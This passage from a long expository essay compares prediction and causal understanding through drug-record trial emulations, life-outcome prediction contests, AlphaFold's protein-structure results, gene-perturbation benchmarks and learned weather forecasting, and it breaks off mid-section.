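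Treated patients die two and a half times as often as untreated ones, although the drug does nothing. This is confounding, with severity as the hidden common cause of treatment and death. With 1,000 patients in each group, the gap of 15 percentage points has a margin of error of about 3 points. With a million in each, the margin is about 0.1 points, so the extra records make an analyst more confident in the wrong answer. Checking against held-out patients does not help, because the same gap will appear there. Someone who only wants to predict which patients are likely to die can use the correlation, as with the umbrella, but a doctor deciding whether to prescribe needs to know whether the drug has an effect, as with the rain dance.

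An analyst who compares treated and untreated patients of the same severity finds that 30 percent of severe cases and 5 percent of mild cases die in both groups. But this works only if the records show severity accurately. If they label one patient in five wrongly, the treated still die more often than the untreated, both among those labelled severe (28.5 percent against 17.5 percent) and among those labelled mild (17.5 percent against 6.5 percent). A randomised trial avoids the problem because random assignment puts about the same share of severe cases in each group, and about the same share of every other kind of patient, including kinds that nobody has thought of.

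### How to imitate a trial with records

In the 1990s the Nurses' Health Study, which followed more than 100,000 American nurses, found about 40 percent less heart disease among women taking hormones after the menopause. A large randomised trial published in 2002 found that a common hormone combination slightly raised the risk. In 2008 Miguel Hernán and colleagues reanalysed the nurses' data as if it came from a trial, comparing women who had just started hormones with women who had not. Most of the disagreement with the trial disappeared once they also allowed for time since menopause and length of follow-up.

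Researchers who use patient records to imitate a trial first specify the trial they would like to run, including its patients, treatment, comparison, outcome and length. They then look for the closest match in the records. They include only people starting a drug, because long-term users are the ones who tolerated it and survived. Where they can, they compare two drugs for the same illness, because patients given one are more like patients given the other than like untreated people.

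They then match patients on the propensity score, the estimated chance that someone with a given set of characteristics $x$ would get the drug:

$$e(x) = P(\text{treated} \mid x).$$

In the example above, with 100 people in each group, the probability of treatment is 0.8 for severe cases and 0.2 for mild ones. Only 20 severe cases went untreated and only 20 mild cases were treated, so the analyst can make 20 pairs of each kind. The expected deaths on each side are then $20 \times 0.30 + 20 \times 0.05 = 7$ out of 40, or 17.5 percent, and the false effect disappears. Matching discards 60 of the 100 patients in each group, which is one reason a huge database is useful. Matching cannot balance anything the records leave out.

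### Thirty-two trials repeated in insurance records

The largest test of this method is RCT-DUPLICATE, a project at Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, funded by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It tried to reproduce 32 drug trials, 30 of them finished and two still running, using three databases of US insurance claims (Wang and Schneeweiss, *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, 2023). For each trial, the team checked that the records contained enough suitable patients, matched them on more than 100 characteristics, and publicly registered its plan before comparing outcomes between the drugs.

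The LEADER trial compared the diabetes drug liraglutide with a placebo and counted heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease. The hazard ratio, which is the rate of these events in the liraglutide group divided by the rate in the placebo group, was 0.87, a 13 percent reduction. Claims databases have no placebo group, so the team repeating the comparison with claims data used people starting another diabetes drug that it expected to have no effect on the heart. Before the team matched similar patients in the two groups, the hazard ratio was 0.57, a reduction more than three times as large as the trial's. After matching, it was 0.82.

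The team had chosen three tests of agreement in advance. The first was whether the database study and the trial gave the same verdict on statistical significance, in the same direction. It gave partial credit to a database study that found a drug superior where the trial had shown only that it was no worse. The second was whether the database estimate fell inside the trial's 95 percent confidence interval. The last was whether the two estimates differed by more than chance would explain, which the team judged by

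$$z = \frac{\hat\theta_{\text{trial}} - \hat\theta_{\text{database}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{trial}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{database}}^2}},$$

where $\hat\theta$ is usually the logarithm of the hazard ratio and $\sigma$ its standard error. A value between −1.96 and 1.96 counts as agreement. For LEADER,

$$z = \frac{-0.139 + 0.198}{\sqrt{0.056^2 + 0.034^2}} \approx 0.9.$$

The team also calculated the correlation between the trials' results and its own. After seeing the results of these comparisons, it divided the trials into 16 that it had imitated closely and 16 that it had not.

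| Agreement with the trials | All 32 | 16 close imitations | Other 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of results | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Same verdict on significance, in full or in part | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Estimate inside the trial's interval | 66% | 88% | 50% |
| Difference no larger than chance allows | 75% | 88% | 69% |

This is an impressive result for records that insurers collect to pay bills, but Wang and Schneeweiss caution that they picked trials that looked feasible to imitate, so the figures do not describe database studies in general. The overall correlation ranges from 0.44 to 0.86 depending on which one or two outlying trials are removed. They also note that they split the imitations into close and loose ones after the fact, that bias and chance might sometimes have cancelled each other out, and that a single trial can be wrong. They conclude that database studies can add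 to trials but cannot replace them. Schneeweiss has been a paid consultant to Aetion, the company whose software the project used.

Some disagreements probably came from information missing from the database. The SAVOR-TIMI trial of an expensive new diabetes drug found no effect on heart disease, with a hazard ratio of 1.00, while the patient records gave 0.81. The comparison group in the records took a much cheaper, older class of drug. Richer patients are more likely to get the expensive drug and tend to be healthier for other reasons, but insurance claims do not record income.

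Other disagreements are harder to attribute to either the trial or the records. IMPACT compared inhalers containing three drugs with inhalers containing two, for people with chronic lung disease. The trial found a ratio of 0.85, which favoured three drugs, while the records gave 1.13, which favoured two. But trial participants had to stop their usual treatment, and 38 percent had already been taking three drugs, so some of those assigned to two lost a drug that was helping them. Doctors would seldom withdraw a helpful drug in practice. They may also give three drugs to sicker patients, which would bias the records against three drugs, and the team could not separate the two explanations.

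### Predicting trials before they finish

An analyst who already knows a trial's result could unintentionally adjust a database study until it agrees. The team therefore also forecast the results of seven trials that were still running. Wang and Schneeweiss (2026) gave the results in *U.S. Food and Drug Administration Webinar on the RCT-DUPLICATE Initiative* in April, when six of the seven trials had reported. Four of the six forecasts fell inside the trial's confidence interval. The closest forecast was for SOUL, a trial of semaglutide tablets and heart disease, with a hazard ratio of 0.85 against the trial's 0.86. The unmatched records would have given 0.54. The agreement with PRONOUNCE, a prostate cancer trial that stopped early, means little because its interval ran from 0.59 to 2.79 and almost any forecast would have fallen inside it.

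The two misses were GRADE, a diabetes trial with a result of 0.79 against a forecast of 1.01, and a comparison of blood thinners with a result of 0.44 against a forecast of 0.67. The team had rated its imitation of GRADE as loose and its imitation of the blood thinner study as close, so being rated close does not guarantee an accurate forecast.

Wang and Schneeweiss, who described checking their work against trials as "a humbling experience", now propose using finished trials to calibrate new database studies. A researcher first reproduces a completed trial of a drug, then uses the same method to study the drug in a new kind of patient, and corrects the result by the error found in the first step. This assumes that the error will be about the same both times, which they say cannot be tested. In one test of this approach, two standard ways of balancing the patient groups gave small errors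 in opposite directions, so one of the corrections would have pushed the result the wrong way.

Comparing results from patient records with trial results can show how far a method errs on questions that trials have already answered. People most want to use the records for questions that no trial has tested. The comparison cannot prove that the method works on those, though a good match gives some reason to trust it when the new question is similar.

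The large databases needed both careful study design and good records to come close to trial results. In the 29 pairs of trials and database studies for which Wang and Schneeweiss give hazard or risk ratios from both, the unmatched estimates missed the trial's by about 30 percent on average and the matched ones by about 17 percent. Matching brought the estimate closer in 21 pairs and moved it away in seven. Both sets of estimates came from studies that copied the trial's rules on who could take part. For a lung cancer trial with a ratio of 0.80, records that passed the team's quality checks gave 0.78, while records that failed gave 0.97 and 2.93.

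For this work the team needed a modest theory of why doctors prescribe a drug and who can afford it, but did not need to know how the drug works in the body. The theory implies, for instance, that comparing a costly new drug with a cheap old one in patient records will make the new one look better than it is. The team flagged this problem for three trials, all of diabetes drugs, and in all three the records made the new drug look better than the trial did.

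## Prediction contests on life outcomes, protein shapes and cell responses

A prediction contest removes the temptation to adjust an analysis until it fits a known answer, which Wang and Schneeweiss guarded against. An organiser gives every team the same data, hides the outcomes for some of the cases, and scores all the predictions, along with a simple baseline, by one measure announced in advance. Machine-learning researchers developed this design, and social scientists have begun to borrow it, as Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) explain in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. Critics cannot attribute unexpectedly good predictions to overfitting, or bad predictions by every team to one team's lack of skill.

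Researchers have run prediction contests with hidden answers on family life and protein shapes. They have also compared programs that predict how cells respond when someone alters their genes, but those comparisons did not use hidden answers.

### When test answers leak into training

Researchers who publish an accuracy figure usually had all the data, including the test cases, while they built their model. Information about the answers can then get into the model, which statisticians call data leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 reviews from 17 fields that had found leakage, affecting 294 papers. By May 2024 the running list on Princeton's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. The rate varies widely. A review in law found errors in 156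 of 171 papers, and one in brain imaging found them in 18 of 122. The list covers only fields where somebody checked for leakage, so it doesn't show how common leakage is in science as a whole.

The crudest mistake is to test a model on the same cases used to build it. A subtler one is to include the test cases when choosing the variables. Suppose the researcher who compared one quantity with a million series of pure noise now has 200 measurements, picks the 37 series that best match all 200, fits a formula to the first 100 measurements and tests it on the other 100. The average of the 37 series will have a correlation of nearly 0.9 with the test measurements, because the researcher used those measurements to select the series. The correlation with new measurements will be about zero.

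Leakage also occurs when a model uses information that nobody would have at the moment of prediction. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for high blood pressure. The sepsis alarm that picked up doctors' suspicions had a similar fault. A test can also mislead if its cases differ from the ones the claim is about. For example, researchers may want to diagnose new patients but test the model on images of patients who also appear in the training data.

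Kapoor and Narayanan looked most closely at civil war prediction. Four papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex machine learning models far outperformed logistic regression, an old statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. All four had leakage. In one, the researchers had filled in missing data using the training and test cases together. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantively better than logistic regression.

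A contest prevents most of these errors because the teams never see the hidden answers. But the hidden cases may not resemble the ones people care about. The winner's score also tends to be slightly too high, because the organisers use the same hidden cases to pick the best entry and to grade it.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

The Fragile Families study follows thousands of children born around 2000 in large American cities, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers interviewed the families when the child was born and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. They also questioned teachers, tested the children and visited their homes. Social scientists had published more than 750 journal articles using these data by the time Salganik and colleagues reported their contest.

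The contest ran from March to August 2017. The organisers gave the teams 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age 9. For half of the families the teams also received six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades, the child's perseverance or "grit", eviction, material hardship, whether the main caregiver had lost a job, and whether the caregiver had taken part in job training. The task was to predict the same outcomes for the other families. The organisers scored the predictions $\hat y_i$ against the true values $y_i$ by

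$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2},$$

where $\bar y$ is the average among the training families. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and anyone can get 0 by guessing the average for everybody.

The best scores among the 160 teams were low, at about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The best score for grades was 0.19, so the typical error was only 10 percent smaller than from predicting the average grade for every child. For a yes-or-no outcome, if the predicted probabilities are right on average, the score equals the average probability given to families where the event happened minus the average given to the rest. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* reports that about 6 percent of the training families had faced eviction. At that rate, a score of 0.05 means that the forecast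 gave evicted families an average risk of about 11 percent and the others about 6 percent.

The baseline used four variables that an expert had chosen: the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the child's birth, and the outcome being predicted, or something close to it, at age 9. The best entries, many of them complex models with thousands of variables, did only somewhat better than the baseline, and many others did worse.

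The teams used quite different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the truth, and averaging them hardly helped. Every team found most children's grades easy to predict and the same few hard, especially when the grades were unusually high or low. The size of an error therefore depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the method.

Salganik and colleagues point out that hundreds of articles claim to explain these children's lives, yet predictions made from the same data were poor. One possible explanation is that social scientists understand less than they thought. Another is that understanding can consist of describing groups or estimating causes, neither of which requires good predictions about individuals. A third is that existing theories are right but don't explain why lives are hard to predict. The contest's results don't show which explanation is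 right, and they cover six outcomes in one study.

### Interviews with forty families

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the grade predictions had missed. They chose many children whose grades were much better or worse than the winning model had predicted, and some whose grades it had predicted well. The person leading each interview did not know how the child had done.

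They divide the squared error into two parts. Let $X$ stand for everything the survey recorded about a child, $Y$ for the child's grades and $\hat f(X)$ for the prediction. Then

$$E\big[(Y-\hat f(X))^2\big] = E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)\big] + E\big[(\hat f(X) - E[Y \mid X])^2\big].$$

The term before the plus sign, the irreducible error, measures how much grades differ between children with identical survey records. No method can remove it without new information about the children. The term after the plus sign, the learning error, measures how far the predictions are from the true average grade for each group of children with identical records. A better method or more cases could reduce it.

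The interviews suggested several sources of irreducible error. Some events came too late to be used in the predictions. A girl whom Lundberg and colleagues call Bella had a stable childhood, but after she turned 9 her father died, her mother became depressed and Bella started to struggle at school. Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4 but reported 1.75, because that term he attended his online school from the basement and played video games. Other facts could have been recorded in time, but no survey question covered them. Lola's elderly neighbour got her ready for school while her mother was in trouble, and her grades were better than predicted. Still other facts were recorded too coarsely. At 9, Hennessey told the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother. This was the lowest answer available, but it did not capture the physical fights and calls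 to the police at home.

Learning error was also likely to be large. A formula that used just 1,000 of the variables and every pair of them would require the teams to estimate 500,500 numbers from data on 2,121 children. Adding more families would reduce only this error. Asking more questions would reduce the irreducible error, but would give a model even more numbers to estimate.

Forty life stories can show possible sources of error, but not how much each one contributes. People also look for causes when they tell their own stories, and some children who lose a parent keep getting good grades. Lundberg and colleagues speculate that low predictability is normal for this kind of survey, and say this needs testing. They allow for exceptions when the forecast covers a very short period or when an earlier value of the outcome predicts the next one well.

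### A whole country's records

A Danish team thought the problem was the data. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2023) used official records on Denmark's six million inhabitants, with dated entries for diagnoses, jobs, income and addresses from 2008 to 2015. The team wrote each life as a series of "sentences" in an artificial language and trained life2vec, a transformer like those used in language models, to fill in missing words and recognise events in the wrong order. They then adapted it to predict which people aged 30 to 55 would die in the following four years.

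On a corrected correlation measure, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, life2vec scored 0.41, 11 percent better than the baselines. Savcisens and colleagues took this as evidence that detailed enough data can make accurate predictions about individuals possible. The gain is real, but it does not contradict the American contest's results, because death often follows a recorded illness, while nobody had such a warning about Charles's basement. The model also did better for people with more health entries. The Danish team chose its own baselines. A simpler neural network could pick up some of the same signals about personality, so the team credited much of life2vec's versatility to the records themselves.

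A Dutch contest in 2024 tested whether more data would help. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*. In the contest, 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some used a survey with known outcomes for 1,382 people. A smaller group also got official registers on about six million people, including their family networks. One team entered a version of life2vec and another a fine-tuned large language model.

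The organisers scored entries by combining precision $P$, the share of predicted births that happened, with recall $R$, the share of actual births that the model predicted:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The best model on the registers was an ensemble of decision trees, a standard method. Its precision of 0.55 and recall of 0.64 gave an F1 score of 0.59, narrowly beating life2vec and the language model, which scored 0.57. A baseline using a few facts such as age and partnership scored only 0.19, so the teams improved on their baseline far more than teams in the American contest did. But the register model improved little when trained on more than about 100,000 people, and the five best models all missed the same 21 percent of births.

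The best survey model scored 0.76. The two scores are not directly comparable because births were more common in the survey sample, but when the organisers tested both models on the same people, the register model still had the larger error, despite its four million training records. The survey's main advantage was that it recorded whether people wanted a child and when, which official forms do not. A baseline using that answer alone scored 0.64, and only 38 percent of the survey entries beat it.

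Sivak and colleagues also estimated the highest score any model could reach. They simulated people with fixed intentions about having children, and let chance decide when couples conceived, which pregnancies failed and when contraception failed. A model that knew everyone's intentions scored at most 0.88 to 0.96 on a population like the one in the registers, depending on how many births resulted from failed contraception. The true maximum is probably lower, since real people change their intentions and their partners. The actual scores were well below the simulated maximum, so chance in conception and pregnancy explains only part of the models' errors.

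New methods may close some of the remaining gap. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) adapted a language model to the life histories of about 65,000 people in a German panel study. Given a person's history up to some point, the model correctly predicted both the next event and the age at which it happened in 35.3 percent of cases, compared with 15.0 percent for the best baseline. Its lead was much smaller when predicting only the type of event, at 61.6 percent compared with 58.2 percent. This task is easier than forecasting a child's grades six years ahead, because some events follow almost automatically from earlier ones, such as the end of military service after its start.

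Savcisens and colleagues attribute the poor scores to thin data, while Salganik and colleagues see practical limits to predicting lives, at least in some settings. The Dutch contest makes it less likely that more records of the usual kind will be enough, but it excluded medical records, which life2vec had, and its results showed room for improvement below the ceiling. Neither group has yet shown how much of the remaining error better information could remove.

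### Protein shapes

A protein is a chain of amino acids, smaller molecules that come in 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Experimenters can read the sequence of amino acids cheaply, but working out the shape can take months or years. Since 1994 the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) has run a contest every two years to test whether computers can predict the shape from the sequence. Laboratories supply proteins whose shapes they have just worked out, or are about to, and keep the results secret until the teams have submitted their predictions.

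The usual score, GDT_TS, is the average of four percentages:

$$\text{GDT\_TS} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4},$$

where $P_d$ is the percentage of amino acids that lie within $d$ ångströms of their true place. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the length of a typical chemical bond. If 75 percent of a chain is within 1 ångström, 95 percent within 2, 99 percent within 4 and all of it within 8, the score is about 92.

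In 2020 DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2, and the median score of the best predictions rose above 90. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, who run the contest, write in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (2025) that AlphaFold 2 "largely solved" structure prediction for single proteins, often with about the accuracy of an experiment. This result is the best evidence in this field for the prediction claim, because the test was blind and the margin was large. Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* now offers more than 260 million predicted structures.

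### What AlphaFold 2 learned and what its builders knew

John Jumper and colleagues at DeepMind published the design in 2021. The program takes a protein's sequence, searches databases for related sequences from other species, and lines them up so that matching positions form columns. These columns contain clues to the protein's shape. For example, a positively charged amino acid at position 10 may touch a negatively charged one at position 50. If a mutation reverses one charge, the protein may stop working unless the other changes too, so over millions of years the two positions tend to change together. If position 10 is positive in half of 1,000 related proteins and position 50 is negative in half, independent changes would produce both charges in about 250 of them. Finding both in 480 suggests that the positions are close together.

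Such correlations can mislead, since two positions may change together because both touch a third, or because the species are closely related. AlphaFold 2's neural network learned to sort out these cases from examples with known answers. It keeps a table with an entry for each pair of positions, and updates the table and the lined-up sequences in turn many times. Its builders designed the updates around triangles of positions because the distances must be consistent. If A is close to B and B is close to C, A cannot be far from C.

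Another part of the network turns the table into a three-dimensional shape. It treats each amino acid as a rigid piece with a position and an orientation, and uses standard bond lengths and angles from chemistry. The program then feeds the result back through the network several times to improve it, and estimates how reliable each part of the shape is.

The known answers came from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive where experimenters deposit structures. PDB-101's *Exploring Structural Biology with Computed Structure Models (CSMs)* describes how AlphaFold 2 and similar programs depend on it. Jumper and colleagues trained AlphaFold 2 on structures released up to April 2018, so the 2020 test proteins were new to it. They also used an early version to predict the shapes of about 350,000 proteins with no known structure, and added the high-confidence parts of those predictions to the training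 data.

The program relied on evolutionary biology to get information from related sequences, on geometry and chemistry for its design, and on half a century of experiments that depended on the physics of how crystals scatter X-rays. It did not need to calculate the forces that fold the chain, as many biophysicists had tried to do for decades. A standard force calculation at the end fixed small clashes between atoms but did not make the shapes more accurate. In that respect data did replace a theory, though the programmers had to build a lot of other knowledge into the network, and the result does not explain how a protein folds into its shape.

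### Where the protein programs still fail

By 2024, progress on single proteins had almost stopped because there was little left to improve. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* found that for every protein, at least one team got the overall fold right. The remaining lower scores came mostly from very large proteins. *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* (Elofsson, 2025) found that AlphaFold 3 was slightly better than AlphaFold 2 on complexes of several proteins, but that the difference disappeared if researchers had AlphaFold 2 generate many candidates and chose among them.

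Other problems turned out to be much harder:

- **RNA.** RNA is a chain molecule like DNA that can also fold into shapes. When no related structure was known, almost all predictions were poor, and neural networks did no better than older methods. Kryshtafovych and colleagues mainly blame the shortage of examples. The Protein Data Bank released only 116 RNA-only structures in 2024.
- **Antibodies.** The immune system makes antibodies afresh, so they share no evolutionary history with the proteins they attach to, and the columns of related sequences contain no clue about how the two fit. Scores were poor for three of eight such targets. The most successful group combined AlphaFold with an older method based on physics.
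- **Several shapes.** Many proteins switch between shapes as they work. Of ten targets with distinct shapes, only one produced an accurate prediction of a shape nobody had seen.
- **Drugs.** AlphaFold 3 placed about half of the drug-like molecules to within 1 ångström, in proteins that drug makers already knew well. Predictions of how tightly a molecule binds were much worse. The best ranking put only about 71 percent of pairs in the right order, where guessing gives 50, and telling the teams the true structure did not help.

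These failures fit the account of how AlphaFold 2 works. It does well where there are many solved examples and many related sequences, and badly where either is missing. CASP (2026) therefore concentrated its 2026 round on the weak areas. It told laboratories in its call for targets that, as a rule of thumb, a protein AlphaFold 3 can model well is probably too easy.

The organisers scheduled the results for the end of November. 毛 and 杨 (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, that a team from Nankai University and the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin had come first in several categories, including antibody complexes. The team's program runs several prediction engines and selects the best candidate. The ranking doesn't show whether the best antibody predictions are now as good as experiments.

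### Predicting what a cell will do

Cells use a gene by copying it into RNA, and the amount of copying is called the gene's expression. Biologists can turn one gene's expression up or down and measure how the expression of all the others changes. Testing every gene, let alone every pair of genes, in every type of cell would be very expensive, so biologists want a program that predicts the results. Several groups have built foundation models to do this. A foundation model is a large neural network trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. These models were trained on measurements of millions of single cells.

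*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested five foundation models and two other neural networks. One experiment used data on leukaemia cells in which biologists had increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. The models were trained on the data for all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the effects for the other half.

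One baseline predicted that nothing would change. Another simply added the effects of the two genes:

$$\hat y_{AB} = y_A + y_B - y_0,$$

where $y_A$ and $y_B$ are the expression levels after switching up each gene alone and $y_0$ is the level in untreated cells. The measurements are logarithms, so if gene A doubles the expression of some other gene and gene B triples it, the baseline predicts a sixfold rise. It uses no data on pairs at all. All seven networks had substantially larger errors than this sum.

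The additive rule cannot, by definition, predict cases in which two genes together have more or less effect than the sum of their separate effects. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 such interactions among 124,000 possible ones. None of the models identified them better than a baseline that assumes nothing changes. For single genes absent from the training data, no network consistently did better than predicting the average effect of the genes in that data.

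The winning method was also simple. It was a linear model first trained on experiments that made the same kind of genetic change in another type of cell. Pretraining on millions of undisturbed cells was hardly better than starting from random numbers. This result fits the distinction between predicting an outcome and knowing how to change it. Data on undisturbed cells show which genes' activity rises and falls together, but the task was to predict what happens when someone changes a gene. Experiments that change genes give direct evidence about that, and observing more undisturbed cells may not.

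Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the builders of the models to check their code, which makes a simple mistake less likely. They note that they used only four data sets, all from cancer cells. Wong, Hill and Moccia of the drug company Pfizer also found a simple method that beat the leading networks (*Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, 2025). In *Systema*, Viñas Torné and colleagues tested two of the same networks and a foundation model on ten data sets and found that simple averages did about as well.

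### A dispute about the score

In October 2025 Miller and colleagues, in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, argued that the fault lay mainly in the scoring. Most genes barely respond to a given change, so an error summed over all of them mostly measures noise. Suppose ten genes out of 1,000 shift by 2 units and the measurements have random errors of about 0.3. Predicting no change gives a total squared error of about

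$$10 \times 2^2 + 1{,}000 \times 0.3^2 = 130.$$

A model that gets the ten important genes exactly right, but is off by about 0.2 on each of the other 990, gives

$$990 \times 0.2^2 + 1{,}000 \times 0.3^2 \approx 130.$$

The score does not distinguish a useful model from one that predicts nothing. If it counts only the ten genes that respond, the totals are about 41 and 1.

Miller and colleagues tested whether 13 measures, on 14 data sets, clearly separated a good prediction, based on duplicate data from the same experiment, from an uninformative one. Several common measures often failed. On the measures that passed, which either compare rankings or give more weight to the genes that respond, the networks beat the averages and the linear baselines, but they beat the additive rule for pairs of genes only in some cases. *Diversity by Design* had argued in June 2025 that the diluted signal in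 such data pushes models towards predicting the average, and found that training them on a weighted error helped.

On the other side of the dispute, Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025) listed strengths and weaknesses for every measure in *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, a talk from that November. They objected that counting only the genes that respond most leaves out all the negative examples, so a model is not penalized for wrongly predicting changes in other genes. They also quoted Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

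A 2026 conference paper, *Where Simple Baselines Fail*, may explain why both sides have evidence. Across nine data sets, baselines nearly solved about 40 percent of the test cases but did poorly on about 30 percent. The networks did better on these harder cases, predicting which genes would respond and in which direction, though not the size of the response. Averaging over all cases hides this gain. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review, concludes that "the jury is still out".

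An organised contest would have settled part of this argument in advance by fixing the measure before anyone saw the scores. Here, both sides proposed measures after they knew which models each measure favoured. The right measure depends on how the model will be used. A drug company looking for a gene that shifts a cell in a certain direction could benefit from a model that is useless for predicting the size of the change.

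### Why the three results differ

| | Life outcomes | Protein shapes | Cell responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well researchers measure the target | Births very well, grades only from the child's own report | To about an ångström for most single proteins | Noisily, with no agreement on which differences count |
| How stable it is | Later events can change it | Most chains fold the same way each time, some switch shape | It varies with the type of cell |
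| Training examples | 2,121 families in the American contest, about 4 million people in the Dutch registers | More than 100,000 solved structures | 100 single genes and 62 pairs in the main test |
| Best result | Slightly better than four variables for the American families, moderate for Dutch births | Close to experiment | No better than sums and averages on the usual scores, better on some hard cases |

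The number of examples matters, as RNA shows, but it does not explain why protein shapes are easier to predict than life outcomes, because the Dutch teams had data on far more people than AlphaFold 2 had structures. How much the input determines the answer matters more. In most cases a protein's sequence nearly determines its shape, so what Lundberg and colleagues call the irreducible error is tiny, and more examples can remove most of the remaining error. Even with four million records of the same kind to learn from, a child's record at age 9 would not determine the child's grades at 15.

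Nobody knows which case applies to cells. A gene's expression after a change may depend mostly on things biologists can measure, in which case more experiments should help, as they did for proteins. The duplicate data that Miller and colleagues used are a first step toward finding out, because they show how well one run of an experiment predicts another.

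## Weather forecasting with and without the equations of physics

Today's atmosphere largely determines tomorrow's weather, but small errors in measuring it grow, and after about two weeks a forecast for a particular day is little better than the seasonal average. Physicists have known the equations that govern moving air for more than a century, and forecasters have solved them on computers since the 1950s. To improve on these forecasts, a learned model must therefore outperform a well-tested theory in daily use, which AlphaFold 2 did not have to do. Several scientists had argued that learned models could not outperform the physics-based forecasts.

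### Waiting for the same weather twice

The simplest way to forecast from records is to find a past day when the weather looked like today's and predict whatever followed it. Meteorologists call such a day an analogue. According to *The prediction of future from the past* (Cecconi, Cencini and colleagues, 2012), the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson, who proposed forecasting by calculation in 1922, had already argued for using equations rather than past patterns.

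In 1969 Edward Lorenz, the meteorologist who founded the modern study of chaos, searched five years of weather data for analogues, or pairs of similar atmospheric states. According to *An Analytic Study of the Predictability*, a thesis he supervised, he compared more than 400,000 pairs and found no good match. Even the closest pair differed by more than half as much as an average pair. In 1994 Huug van den Dool calculated that a record would have to cover about $10^{30}$ years to contain two states of an area as large as the Northern Hemisphere that matched to within measurement error. The US government article *Why Past ENSO Cases Aren’t the Key to Predicting the Current Case* still cites this figure.

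Hosni and Vulpiani (2017), in *Forecasting in Light of Big Data*, turned this into a direct reply to Anderson. Suppose that $D$ independent numbers describe the state of a system, and that a match must agree on each of them to within a fraction $\epsilon$ of its range. The chance that a past state matches is roughly $\epsilon^D$, so the average wait for a match is about

$$T \approx \epsilon^{-D}.$$

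With $\epsilon = 0.05$ and one record a day, finding an analogue takes about 8,000 days of records, or 22 years, if three numbers describe the system. With ten numbers, it takes $20^{10}$ days, which is about 28 billion years, or twice the age of the universe. People can predict tides from past tides because only a few numbers matter, but describing the atmosphere takes far more than ten. Hosni and Vulpiani added that without a theory, a forecaster with only past records can only look for analogues.

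They also argued that more detail can make a forecast worse. Richardson's equations were correct, but they described fast waves that do not affect the weather. Forecasts became practical only when Jule Charney and John von Neumann used simplified equations that left those waves out.

### How forecasters solve the equations

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into boxes, each with its own temperature, pressure, wind and humidity. The equations give the rate at which each of these changes. For temperature, with the wind blowing along one direction only, the equation is roughly

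$$\frac{\partial T}{\partial t} = -u\,\frac{\partial T}{\partial x} + Q,$$

where $u$ is the wind speed, $\partial T/\partial x$ is how fast the temperature rises in the direction the wind is blowing, and $Q$ is heating from sunlight, condensation and so on. If a wind of 10 metres per second blows from a region that gets colder by 1 degree every 100 kilometres, the air cools by 0.06 degrees in ten minutes. The computer makes a small change like this in every box, recalculates all the rates and repeats the process until it reaches the day it is forecasting.

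The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which serves 35 countries, runs a model of this kind called the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), with boxes about 9 kilometres wide. Gusts and small clouds are smaller than a box, so the model represents them with approximate formulas, which add errors. Smaller boxes help, but Shipway, Bain and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* that halving the width takes about eight times the computing power. Because small errors grow, ECMWF also runs an ensemble of about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting points. If 15 of the 50 produce rain, the chance of rain is about 30 percent.

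No network of instruments measures every box. Forecasters fill the gaps by data assimilation, which combines a recent short forecast with new observations. Suppose the forecast for one box is 14 degrees with a typical error of 1 degree, and a thermometer there reads 16 with a typical error of 0.5. The best estimate gives more weight to the more reliable number:

$$14 + \frac{1^2}{1^2 + 0.5^2} \times (16 - 14) = 15.6.$$

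Where there is no thermometer, the model estimates the temperature from measurements made elsewhere. A reanalysis applies a single version of this procedure to decades of old observations to produce a complete record of the past atmosphere, including places where nobody took measurements. The most widely used reanalysis is ECMWF's ERA5. According to *GraphDOP* (2024), the leading learned weather models had all been trained on reanalysis data.

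### A network that takes six-hour steps

A learned model replaces the equations with a neural network $N_\theta$, whose adjustable numbers are $\theta$:

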